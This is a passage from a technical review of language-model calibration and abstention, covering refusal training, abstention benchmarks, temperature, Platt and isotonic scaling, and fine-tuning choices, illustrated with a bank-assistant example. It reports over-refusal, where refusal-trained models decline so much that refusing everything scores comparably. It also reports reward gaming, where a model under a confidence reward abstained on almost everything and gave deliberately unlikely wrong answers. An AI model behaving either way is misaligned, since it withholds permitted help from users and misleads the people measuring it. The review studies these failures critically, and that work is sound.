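| Refuses everything | Undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The refusal-trained model scores better than the original on three of the four measures, but worse on all four than the original with a confidence threshold. At this penalty for mistakes, the bank would get a higher U by refusing every question than by using the refusal-trained model. The reliability score has no category for questions that the original got wrong and the refusal-trained model gets right.

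A test can also pair nearly identical tasks, one that the model should act on and one where it should hold back. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 263 such pairs to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and counted a pair only if the agent handled both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. An evaluator could build similar pairs to test for over-refusal, such as a request for help breaking into a flat and a question about how locks work.

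All these scores depend on recognising refusals. Moon found that language models used as graders counted many replies as abstentions even though the first sentence contained no phrase such as "I don't know". In one set of prompts, 12.7% of replies abstained explicitly in the first sentence and another 7.7% abstained without doing so. A program that searches for stock phrases will miss the second group, and it might miss more after fine-tuning for tone, since the model's new wording may not match the phrases on its list.

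### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed an early and influential way to base refusals on a model's own mistakes. They had the model answer every training question, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" to an answer if the model had originally got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not. A variant replaced the answer with a statement such as "I do not know" on the questions the model had missed.

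The R-Tuning experiments started from base models, OpenLLaMA 3B and LLaMA 7B and 13B, and compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The main measure was average precision, which is higher when a model's right answers rank above its wrong ones in confidence. R-Tuning scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, but often by less than a point. The largest gains came from the 13B model, including a rise from 51.9 to 68.9 on MMLU subjects that appeared in training.

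The models also declined 87% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats. Models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1% to 35%. But these sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

Zhang and colleagues checked for question selection by scoring the untuned model on the questions that the fine-tuned model answered. On familiar MMLU subjects, the fine-tuned LLaMA 7B answered only 9.6% of the questions and got 46.4% of those right. The untuned model got 26.8% right on the whole test and 41.2% right on the same 9.6%. The choice of questions therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 20-point gap between 26.8% and 46.4%. The other five points rest on about 230 questions and could easily be noise. The fine-tuned OpenLLaMA 3B answered 5.8% of the questions, and its untuned version did slightly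 worse on those than on the whole test, so refusing did not filter out the harder questions.

The results conflict on whether such refusals carry over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of five datasets and found higher average precision on a sixth. They call refusing a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. Wen and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues, who found that this kind of training generalised poorly across subjects and models.

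An and Xu's results are closer to the second view. They used R-Tuning to train Llama 3 8B, a chat model, on factual questions from ParaRel. Its reliability was 79.0 on new ParaRel questions but 49.5 on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68.4% to 26.3%, though this apparently counts abstentions as misses. With Qwen2.5 7B, reliability was 82.7 on ParaRel and 54.4 on TriviaQA.

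The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. Average precision depends on how the model's confidence ranks its answers, while reliability depends on the threshold between answering and declining. A model could still rank its answers fairly well on new subjects but decline far too many questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained on five kinds of question, while An and Xu used one.

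An and Xu propose reinforcement learning instead. The model writes ten answers to each question and labels each one "sure" or "unsure". A separate model groups the answers that mean the same thing. Training rewards a "sure" answer if its group has at least five members, and an "unsure" answer if its group is smaller. If six of the ten answers are Canberra and three are Sydney, "Canberra, sure" and "Sydney, unsure" both get the reward.

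The table shows reliability for Llama 3 8B with this method and three others. The methods in the middle two rows both use one uncertainty score per question and the same training data, so they differ mainly in the kind of training.

| Method | ParaRel (training subject) | TriviaQA (new) |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 |
| SFT with one uncertainty score per question | 76.6 | 47.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with the same score | 73.9 | 65.0 |
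| Reinforcement learning with a reward for each answer | 74.3 | 70.8 |

Most of the gain on TriviaQA comes from switching to reinforcement learning, and the reward for each answer adds about six points. R-Tuning still performs best of the four on the subject it was trained on.

The confidence reward depends on whether the answers agree, not on whether they are correct. If nine of the ten answers are the same mistake, the model is rewarded for expressing high confidence in it. An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers. When they removed it, the model abstained on almost every question, because it could get the confidence reward by giving unlikely wrong answers and expressing low confidence in them.

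### Training that reduces refusals

Fine-tuning for other purposes can make a model decline less often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. The main score was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained.

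Recall was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill (built on Llama 3.3 70B) and s1.1 (built on Qwen2.5 32B), had been further trained to work through problems step by step. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions. The comparison covers only two reasoning models, neither of them recent, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

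The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models detected internally that a problem had no solution but failed to abstain. If so, their answers can sound certain even when there is some internal signal that the answers are wrong.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked recall through the training of one series of models, Tülu 3. SFT and then preference training raised recall on most kinds of question, though SFT sharply lowered it where essential information was missing. Recall fell in the final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct results. The researchers suspect that rewarding definite answers teaches models to give them. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so its errors matter more for small differences between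 stages than for a gap of 24%.

A fine-tune with no refusals in its data may therefore still change how often the model abstains. If the model abstains less, the test would include harder questions that it previously declined, which could raise ECE through the same selection effect in reverse. Evaluators should report the refusal rate for tone and persona fine-tunes too, so that readers can check for this effect.

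### Abstaining at a stated threshold

A model that could adjust its refusals to a threshold in the prompt wouldn't need separate training for each level of caution. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question and telling the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below a threshold such as 75%. Moon tested this on supervised fine-tuned, preference-trained and final versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using trivia and other short factual questions.

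With the rule alone and a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Changing the threshold had little effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. In a separate test, Moon showed the models their own answers and the probability that each was right, and they still barely responded to the threshold.

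Moon then used LoRA to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, on about 2,300 trivia questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 50%, the model answered 31% of new questions. At 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, though it should have answered more than at 50%. At 75%, it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still undid its abstention.

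Refusals that depend this much on wording are a poor substitute for a threshold on the model's confidence. Moon also applied such a threshold outside the model to a recalibrated version of P(True). At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy. At 75% they answered 17% with 82% accuracy, and at 90% they answered 4% with 89% accuracy. The method needs labelled questions similar to those in use. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the result at the 75% threshold was worse than never answering.

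### Calibration on the answered questions

None of these studies measures ECE on the answered questions before and after refusal training, though others may have done so. Zhang and colleagues come closest, reporting a lower ECE for one version of R-Tuning than for ordinary fine-tuning. That version answers every question and labels each answer as sure or unsure, so the comparison doesn't involve refused questions. The comparison is also with another fine-tuned model, not with the original model.

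A direct test would need each model to answer every question, including those the refusal-trained model normally declines. Moon obtained such answers with a prompt telling the model never to abstain. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can instead start the reply with "Answer:". The test questions must be harmless to avoid pushing the model into answering requests it should refuse.

The evaluator can then compute ECE for the original, the neutral control and the refusal-trained model, first on all the questions and then on only those the refusal-trained model answers under its normal prompt. In the bank's example, the original and the refusal-trained model both have an ECE of 0.05 on all 1,000 questions and 0.036 on the 700 that the refusal-trained model answers. If the refusal-trained model's ECE on all 1,000 questions had risen to 0.08, the training would have worsened its calibration,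 even if dropping the refused questions still made it look better calibrated than the original.

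## Restoring calibration with temperature scaling

If a fine-tuned model is more overconfident than its control, the easiest fix is to correct its confidence without changing its weights. Temperature scaling does this with a single number. It works well when fine-tuning has only stretched the confidence scale. It can't restore lost accuracy, and it does little for a model whose confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

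### Dividing the logits by one number

The method divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

With T = 2, the logits 4, 2, 1 and 1 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the confidence in A falls from 0.81 to 0.55. Confidence falls when T is above 1 and rises when T is below 1. As T grows, the probabilities of the four options approach 25% each.

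To choose T, the evaluator needs held-out questions, which have known answers and don't appear in the fine-tuning data. The best T minimises the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct options over n such questions:

NLL(T) = −(1/n) Σ_q ln p_T(correct option of question q)

Fitting the temperature T uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but only T can change. The evaluator then applies T to a second set of questions and computes ECE on those, because computing it on the questions used for fitting would make the result look too good.

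The method comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on image and document classifiers. Fitting one number cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories. The method gave no improvement on a set of news documents where ECE was already below 1%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the underlying formula to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox for whether probability forecasts vary too much or too little.

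Mattei and Loureiro also describe how the fit can fail when the model gets every fitting question right. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence to 100%. If the model gets at least one question wrong, the loss has a single lowest point, which any standard optimiser will find. A model with 97% accuracy has about a one in five chance of making no mistakes on 50 questions. A simple safeguard is to require T to be at least 1.

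Many services let users set a sampling temperature, which uses the same formula to make generated text more or less varied. Setting it to 2 would change what the bank's assistant writes. For calibration, the bank generates answers as usual and applies T only when computing the confidence.

### Rescaling the confident model

The bank's confident model gave 100, 200 and 700 answers at confidences of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. With only one confidence per answer, the bank can treat that number as the probability that the answer is right. The logit of a confidence c is then ln(c/(1 − c)), and dividing it by a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and the square root is about 4.36 to 1, or a confidence of 0.813.

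The table shows the confidences at four values of T. T = 2 is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The fitted values minimise NLL on all 1,000 questions, although a real evaluation would use separate questions for fitting and testing.

| Temperature | 0.55 becomes | 0.75 becomes | 0.95 becomes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.950 | 0.150 |
| 1.34 (fitted to the original model) | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.900 | 0.102 |
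| 2 | 0.525 | 0.634 | 0.813 | 0.030 |
| 2.08 (fitted to the confident model) | 0.524 | 0.629 | 0.805 | 0.035 |
| *Share right* | *0.400* | *0.550* | *0.814* | |

At T = 2, the average loss falls from 0.647 to 0.547. Most of the gain comes from the 130 wrong answers given at 0.95 confidence. Each adds 1.68 to the total loss instead of 3.00, while each right answer in that group adds 0.21 instead of 0.05. The fitted T of 2.08 gives a slightly higher ECE than T = 2 because the fit minimises NLL rather than ECE.

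The remaining error is in the two smaller groups. The 0.95 group needs a T of about 2.0 and the 0.75 group a T of about 5.5, so no single T fits both, and the largest group has the most influence on the fitted value. No T can correct the 0.55 group, because only 40% of its answers are right and rescaling can't bring a confidence from above 50% to below it. Raising T moves the odds towards 1 to 1 but never past it.

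This floor of 50% comes from treating each answer as either right or wrong. Rescaling the probabilities of all four letters together lowers the floor to 25%. For example, if the letters have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, the top one falls to 0.40 at T = 2. An evaluator with access to all four probabilities should therefore use this method.

A fair comparison requires rescaling the original model too. Its own fitted T of 1.34 lowers its ECE from 0.05 to 0.013, so the confident model is still worse calibrated after both are rescaled.

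After rescaling with T = 2, no answer reaches the bank's threshold of 0.9, so all 1,000 would go to staff unless the bank lowers the threshold to 0.8. Customers would then get the same 700 answers as before the correction, but the confidences would reflect how often those answers are wrong.

### What one temperature cannot repair

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the model's chosen answer doesn't change. A warm model that gets 65% of its answers right will still get 65% right, but with lower confidence in every answer. The wording also stays the same, so customers will still read "without question" beside an answer that the bank's software now scores at 0.63.

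Temperature scaling barely changes discrimination. When each answer has a single right-or-wrong score, discrimination doesn't change at all, because rescaling preserves the order of the scores. With three or more options, rescaling can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose the options for one question have probabilities of about 0.51, 0.49 and 0.0002, and those for another have 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185. At T = 2, the top probabilities become about 0.50 and 0.48, so the first answer now has the higher confidence. The second answer's confidence falls more because it loses probability to two weaker options, while the first has only one serious alternative, which is almost as probable. Such swaps can slightly improve or worsen discrimination, but they don't add any information about which answers are right.

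A single T also can't correct both overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. Suppose half the bank's questions concern mortgages, where the model has 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time. The other half concern current accounts, where it has 70% confidence and is right 85% of the time. Mortgages need a T of 2 and accounts a T of about 0.5. The best single T is about 1.4, which lowers the two confidences to 83% and 65%. ECE falls only from 0.15 to 0.14, and underconfidence about accounts grows from 15 points to 20.

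A temperature T fitted before a fine-tune doesn't carry over to the new model. In the table, the confident model still has an ECE of 0.10 when rescaled with the original model's T, so a bank that already rescales its model has to fit T again after every fine-tune.

### Matrix scaling and temperatures that vary by question

Guo and colleagues also tested matrix scaling, which Sahoo used on his three models. Its matrix and offsets can correct errors that a single T can't. Suppose fine-tuning has added 1.5 to the logit of option A on every question, regardless of the option's content. If the logits on a question are now 3, 2.4, 1 and 1, the model answers A. An offset of −1.5 for A changes them to 1.5, 2.4, 1 and 1, so the model answers B.

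Changing a model's answers can raise accuracy, as it did in Sahoo's models, but can also lower it. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the chosen answer, so any more flexible correction that keeps the answers has to be nonlinear.

Fitting more parameters also takes more data. Sahoo fitted 20 parameters for four options, but the same method would need 10,100 for 100 options. On the 110-layer network where temperature scaling had cut ECE to 1.3%, matrix scaling raised ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting on small validation sets.

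The questions used for fitting can also introduce faults. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. A model that always answered A would have scored 100%, and a matrix fitted to those questions would learn to favour A. Shen shuffled the options before testing, which is a sensible precaution for any test based on answer letters.

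The correction can also depend on the question. Mattei and Loureiro cite several methods in which a small neural network chooses T for each input. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) groups similar inputs by their content and confidence, then fits a separate correction to each group. A simple version for the bank would use one T for mortgages and another for accounts. Confidence would fall from 90% to 75% on mortgage answers and rise from 70% to 85% on account answers. Account answers would then rank above mortgage answers, so unlike a single T, this method could improve discrimination across the whole queue. However, each topic would need its own labelled questions.

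### Platt scaling and isotonic regression for stated confidence

A stated percentage has no logits behind it that correspond to the answer options, but the evaluator can convert it to log-odds and rescale it in the same way. Platt scaling adds an offset to this:

c' = σ(a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This is temperature scaling when a = 1/T and b = 0. The offset b lets the corrected confidence fall below 50%. For the bank's confident model, a = 0.69 and b = −0.55 change the three confidences to 0.399, 0.552 and 0.815. These almost exactly match the shares of right answers and lower ECE to about 0.001, though real data rarely fit this well.

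The offset matters most for models that state high confidence and are usually wrong. Shen asked 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a percentage confidence on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on TruthfulQA. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions and tested it on the rest. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, and its ECE was 0.687. The best T reduced the ECE to 0.262, close to the difference between the 50% floor and the model's accuracy. Platt scaling, which includes the offset, reduced it to 0.030. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the fitted T reached the search limit of 100 because no finite value was large enough.

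*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence after fitting each method on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
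| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

On MMLU, temperature scaling did as well as Platt scaling. In the other three rows, ECE above 0.5 suggests the models were right less than half the time, so the 50% floor would explain most of the error that remained after temperature scaling. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), whose method corrects the confidence readers infer from a model's wording and then rewrites the reply to match, also found Platt scaling consistently better than temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

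Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. It replaces each confidence with the share of right answers at that level, and merges neighbouring levels that are out of order. Suppose a model gives 100 answers each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and is right on 50%, 65%, 60% and 80% of them. The 70% and 80% levels are out of order, so both become 62.5%.

Isotonic regression can fit calibration curves that Platt scaling can't, but it merges different confidence levels. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct levels to 5.3, leaving fewer places to set a threshold. Platt scaling kept all the levels and had a similar ECE, so Shen used it for his threshold tests.

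Neither method helps if the model gives every answer 95% confidence, because both would move every answer to the same corrected figure and staff still couldn't tell which ones to check. Gemma 3 12B came close to this. It got 89.2% of Shen's science questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, hardly better than chance. Platt scaling lowered its ECE from 0.068 to 0.051 but didn't change the AUROC. A very low ECE after Platt scaling, like the 0.008 in the table, is therefore not evidence that the confidence has become useful for finding errors.

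Dividing by T has no effect on answers with exactly 100% confidence, because their log-odds are infinite. The evaluator can cap their confidence at 99%, or fit the logistic regression to the percentage itself, as *Pinocchio* (2026) does. A new fit is also needed when the confidence prompt changes, for example to show the answer as the user's.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Some commercial services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens but not the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that these probabilities are enough for temperature scaling, because using log probabilities in place of logits gives exactly the same result. With letter probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 and T = 2, the evaluator takes the square roots, 0.90, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.20, and divides 0.90 by their sum to get 0.55, the same result as from the logits.

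If the service returns only text, the evaluator can apply Platt scaling to the confidence percentage the model states or measure agreement across repeated samples. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) measures agreement by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing, then uses isotonic regression to turn each group's share of the samples into a probability of being right. If six of ten samples say Canberra, and answers with that share were right 45% of the time on the questions used to fit the regression, the confidence in Canberra becomes 45%.

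When these signals are weak, the evaluator can add others. *Pinocchio* tests a regression that combines stated confidence with reply length, and a score that counts how many of five answers from a small open model agree with the hidden model's answer. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) describes a method that groups related questions, measures the hidden model's accuracy on each group and trains a separate model to predict that accuracy. These methods can improve discrimination as well as calibration because they add new information, but they also depend on more things that a fine-tune can change. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, so a correction based on length would probably drift after a fine-tune for warmth.

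For free-text answers, an evaluator with access to the logits can rescale either the finished confidence score or the logits of every token. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) rescales the token logits. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can have unexpected effects. In their two-token example, raising the temperature makes each choice of token more uncertain, but over part of the temperature range it makes the whole sequence less uncertain, because it shifts probability towards a first token whose continuation is nearly fixed. Rescaling the finished score avoids this problem, though they haven't tested whether the problem matters in real language models.

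### Tests on chat models and under a change of domain

Nobody seems to have published a test of temperature scaling on a chat model before and after a narrow fine-tune for tone, persona or refusals, with a neutral control. The closest evidence comes from chat models after preference training or reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues found that miscalibration in these models was consistently due to sharpening, which pushes confidences towards zero or one. This is roughly the kind of error that a temperature above 1 corrects.

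It is less clear how well a fitted T works on other questions, and two studies of the same four chat models reached different results. In the first, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted T on questions from MMLU, a medical examination and a set of elementary science questions, then tested it on new questions from the same sources. ECE fell in all four models, for example from 0.195 to 0.113 in a Llama 3.1 8B model. It also fell in all four on ARC-Challenge, which wasn't used for fitting, but the amount varied widely. ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022 in Vicuna 7B, but only from 0.133 to 0.116 in OLMo 2 7B.

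Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change of domain in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. Their out-of-domain condition used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with example replies, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. The table shows ECE without rescaling and in their two conditions.

| Model | No rescaling | T from general instructions | T from similar questions |
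|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted on questions similar to the test questions worked well for all four models. A temperature fitted on general instructions left two of them worse calibrated than no correction. For Llama, it must have moved confidence in the wrong direction or much too far.

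The results are compatible if the distance between domains affects how well T transfers. Xiao and colleagues fitted T on one set of exam questions and applied it to another, and the model answered both with letters. Jin and colleagues fitted T on written replies and applied it to letter answers, so their T may reflect how sharply the model predicts ordinary text more than its confidence in an answer. Both teams used temperature scaling as a baseline for their own training methods, so they had less reason to optimize it. The four models are also fairly old. Still, a bank that fitted T on a public exam set and applied it to customers' questions would risk a similar mismatch.

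In Shen's results for stated confidence, the best T for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on school science and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, both multiple-choice tests. The models' median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% on every test while accuracy varied, so the harder questions needed a much larger correction. Over the 14 combinations of model and question set where a finite T existed, average ECE was 0.157 with one T for everything, 0.155 with a separate T for each question set, and 0.072 with a separate T for each model on each question set. A T fitted to a different model or a different task is unlikely to be good enough.

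Thresholds transferred just as badly. Shen chose confidence thresholds on the science questions to keep errors below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. When he fitted T separately for each task, the excess fell from 12.6 points to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B but stayed near 30 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.519 on those questions, so a threshold could do almost nothing to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

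Unlike rescaling, further training can improve AUROC as well as calibration. When Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B additional supervised fine-tuning, its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

### Deciding whether rescaling is enough

The bank can settle the question in the following order, using the neutral control and the paired intervals from its earlier tests.

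1. **Check accuracy first.** If the fine-tuned model makes more mistakes than its control, rescaling can make its confidence reflect them but can't remove them. The bank has to decide whether it can accept the lower accuracy or needs to change the training.

2. **Compare the risk-coverage curves before rescaling anything.** If the curves meet at the coverage the bank needs, as the confident model's and the original's do at 70%, a correction and a new threshold would be enough. If the fine-tuned model's error rate is higher there, as the confident model's is at 40%, neither temperature nor Platt scaling will close the gap, and the bank can stop here and change the fine-tune.

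3. **Collect fitting questions from real use.** They should include the topics and the kinds of user message that the model will meet, with checked answers. For scores like the confident model's, 200 questions would give a 95% interval for T from about 1.6 to 2.9, and 1,000 would narrow it to about 1.8 to 2.4.

4. **Fit each model separately.** The original, the control and the fine-tuned model each need their own T for answer probabilities and their own Platt correction for stated confidence. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) arranges its comparison this way, applying four standard corrections to a Llama 3.3 70B chat model and to a LoRA fine-tune of it.

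5. **Test on new questions, topic by topic.** If ECE is close to the rescaled control's in every topic, one correction is enough. If some topics are still overconfident and others underconfident, the bank needs separate corrections or a different fine-tune. The test should include at least one topic that was absent from the fitting questions, since customers will ask about things the bank didn't expect.

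6. **Choose a new threshold and allow for chance.** Suppose 80 of 200 test answers pass the threshold and 8 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, which is the upper end of an exact one-sided 95% interval. Shen required this upper limit, with a further allowance for having tried several thresholds, to stay below the permitted error rate. Only 3 of his 22 combinations passed at a 20% limit, and none at 10%.

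7. **Repeat the fit after every change** to the weights, the system prompt or the confidence prompt. Between changes, staff can check a random sample of the answers that went straight to customers, because errors above the threshold never reach the review queue.

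## Training choices that limit the damage

When rescaling isn't enough, the bank has to change the fine-tuning. It can take smaller training steps, choose different examples or add a term to the loss. Most experiments on these choices used facts or exam questions as training data, so applying their results to tone is partly inference.

### The learning rate

Fine-tuning can damage old abilities because the new task changes the same weights that support them. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proves an upper limit on the damage from one training step:

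increase in loss on old tasks ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the average loss on the current batch of examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The loss matters because training on a token changes the logits more when the model gives that token a lower probability.

The paper's schedule, FINCH, divides a base learning rate by the square root of the recent average loss, up to a cap of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With a base rate of 10⁻⁵, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a loss of 0.04 raises it to the cap. The theorem doesn't show how close real damage comes to the limit, so the evidence for the schedule comes from experiments.

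In the main experiment, Qwen3 4B learned facts about 200 invented authors. The researchers then gave it multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the changes from the original model, with the Brier score multiplied by 100.

| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
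| Original model | 53.5% | – | – |
| SFT of all weights | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| SFT that skips surprising tokens | 53.8% | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |

Skipping surprising tokens did the least harm, but the model learned almost nothing. With FINCH, the model learned as much as with ordinary SFT, and its Brier score rose by 9.1 points instead of 14.7. Part of each rise comes from lost accuracy. When a right answer becomes wrong and its confidence c stays the same, its contribution to the Brier score rises by 2c − 1. At 90% confidence, SFT's 13.9-point loss of accuracy would account for about 11 points of its rise, leaving fewer than 4 unexplained. FINCH's lost accuracy would account for only about 2 points of its rise, leaving about 7 unexplained.

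FINCH may therefore have preserved the model's accuracy rather than its confidence. If the model's average confidence in the lost correct answers was above 75%, the preserved accuracy would account for FINCH's whole advantage. This split between accuracy and confidence is approximate, because the researchers measured confidence with a separate prompt.

LoRA gave no protection in this experiment. It also raised the Brier score more than ordinary SFT when the model learned chemistry (5.2 points against 1.4) and when it learned to follow instructions in Galician (12.7 against 6.2). FINCH raised the score less than SFT on Galician (3.3 points) but more on chemistry (2.6). The learning rates may explain LoRA's poor results. The lowest rate tried for LoRA was 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the highest tried for SFT. The researchers also chose each model's checkpoint by its performance on the new task, which favours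 longer training.

A lower fixed learning rate is the simplest alternative. It cut the average drop on four general benchmarks from 9.6 points to 1.5, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. The trade-off may be better for a change of tone, which requires the model to learn a few habits of wording instead of 200 biographies.

FINCH is a doubtful choice for tone fine-tuning. It raises the learning rate when the loss is low, which happens once the model has picked up the new wording. Further training may then do little except make the model more confident.

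### Examples the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for that concern in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, which tested how a model's prior knowledge of its training examples affects calibration. They asked Llama 3 8B each training question with ten different sets of solved examples. They counted a question as known if the model's most probable answer was right every time, and as unknown if the model never got it right, even with random sampling.

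They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of science questions with different shares of known examples. ECE generally rose with the share of known examples, both on similar questions and on other subjects. In one comparison, accuracy on the test questions stopped improving after about 200 steps of training on known examples, but confidence kept rising. With unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. Training on known examples also led to weaker discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown examples.

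The gradient of the loss helps explain this. With known examples, the model's top answer is always correct, so training keeps raising its probability and never penalises confident mistakes. Training on unknown examples does penalise them.

Removing known examples wasn't a reliable solution. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on one set of science questions (ARC-Challenge) and got worse on another (OpenBookQA). They instead kept all the examples and added a second term to the loss for the known ones:

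loss = cross-entropy + α × calibration term (known examples only)

The calibration term can be label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the right token from 100%. With a target of 90%, training raises the token's probability only up to 90% and lowers it if it goes higher. The method applies the term only to examples it classes as known, meaning those whose loss is below a threshold. It resets the threshold every epoch using a sample of training questions. Applying the term to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

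The table shows the ECE (in per cent) of Llama 3 8B after LoRA fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. The last two rows are MMLU subjects.

| Test | Ordinary SFT | SFT, then temperature scaling | Smoothing on known examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.0 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| Business | 18.4 | 16.1 | 9.8 |
| Psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 14.8 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the method adds no computation once the model is in use. But temperature scaling was much less effective in this comparison than in Jin and colleagues' tests with similar questions, so the results may overstate the new method's advantage. They also leave out the original model, so they show that the method limits the damage from ordinary SFT but not whether any damage remains.

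The same study reports a different result for LoRA. Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 16.5% after LoRA fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge and 29.8% after fine-tuning of all its weights. However, accuracy was also 14.6 points higher with LoRA, which is enough to explain the 13-point difference in ECE. Together, the two studies suggest that LoRA alone doesn't protect calibration and that its settings matter a great deal.

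### Why tone data may be a hard case

Wang and colleagues didn't test tone data, but their results suggest that calibration could be hard to preserve when training on it. A developer who rewrites a model's own replies to sound more confident mostly trains it on things it already says. Such data doesn't improve accuracy, so there may be no early period in which accuracy and confidence rise together. Removing the examples the model already knows would remove most of the dataset.

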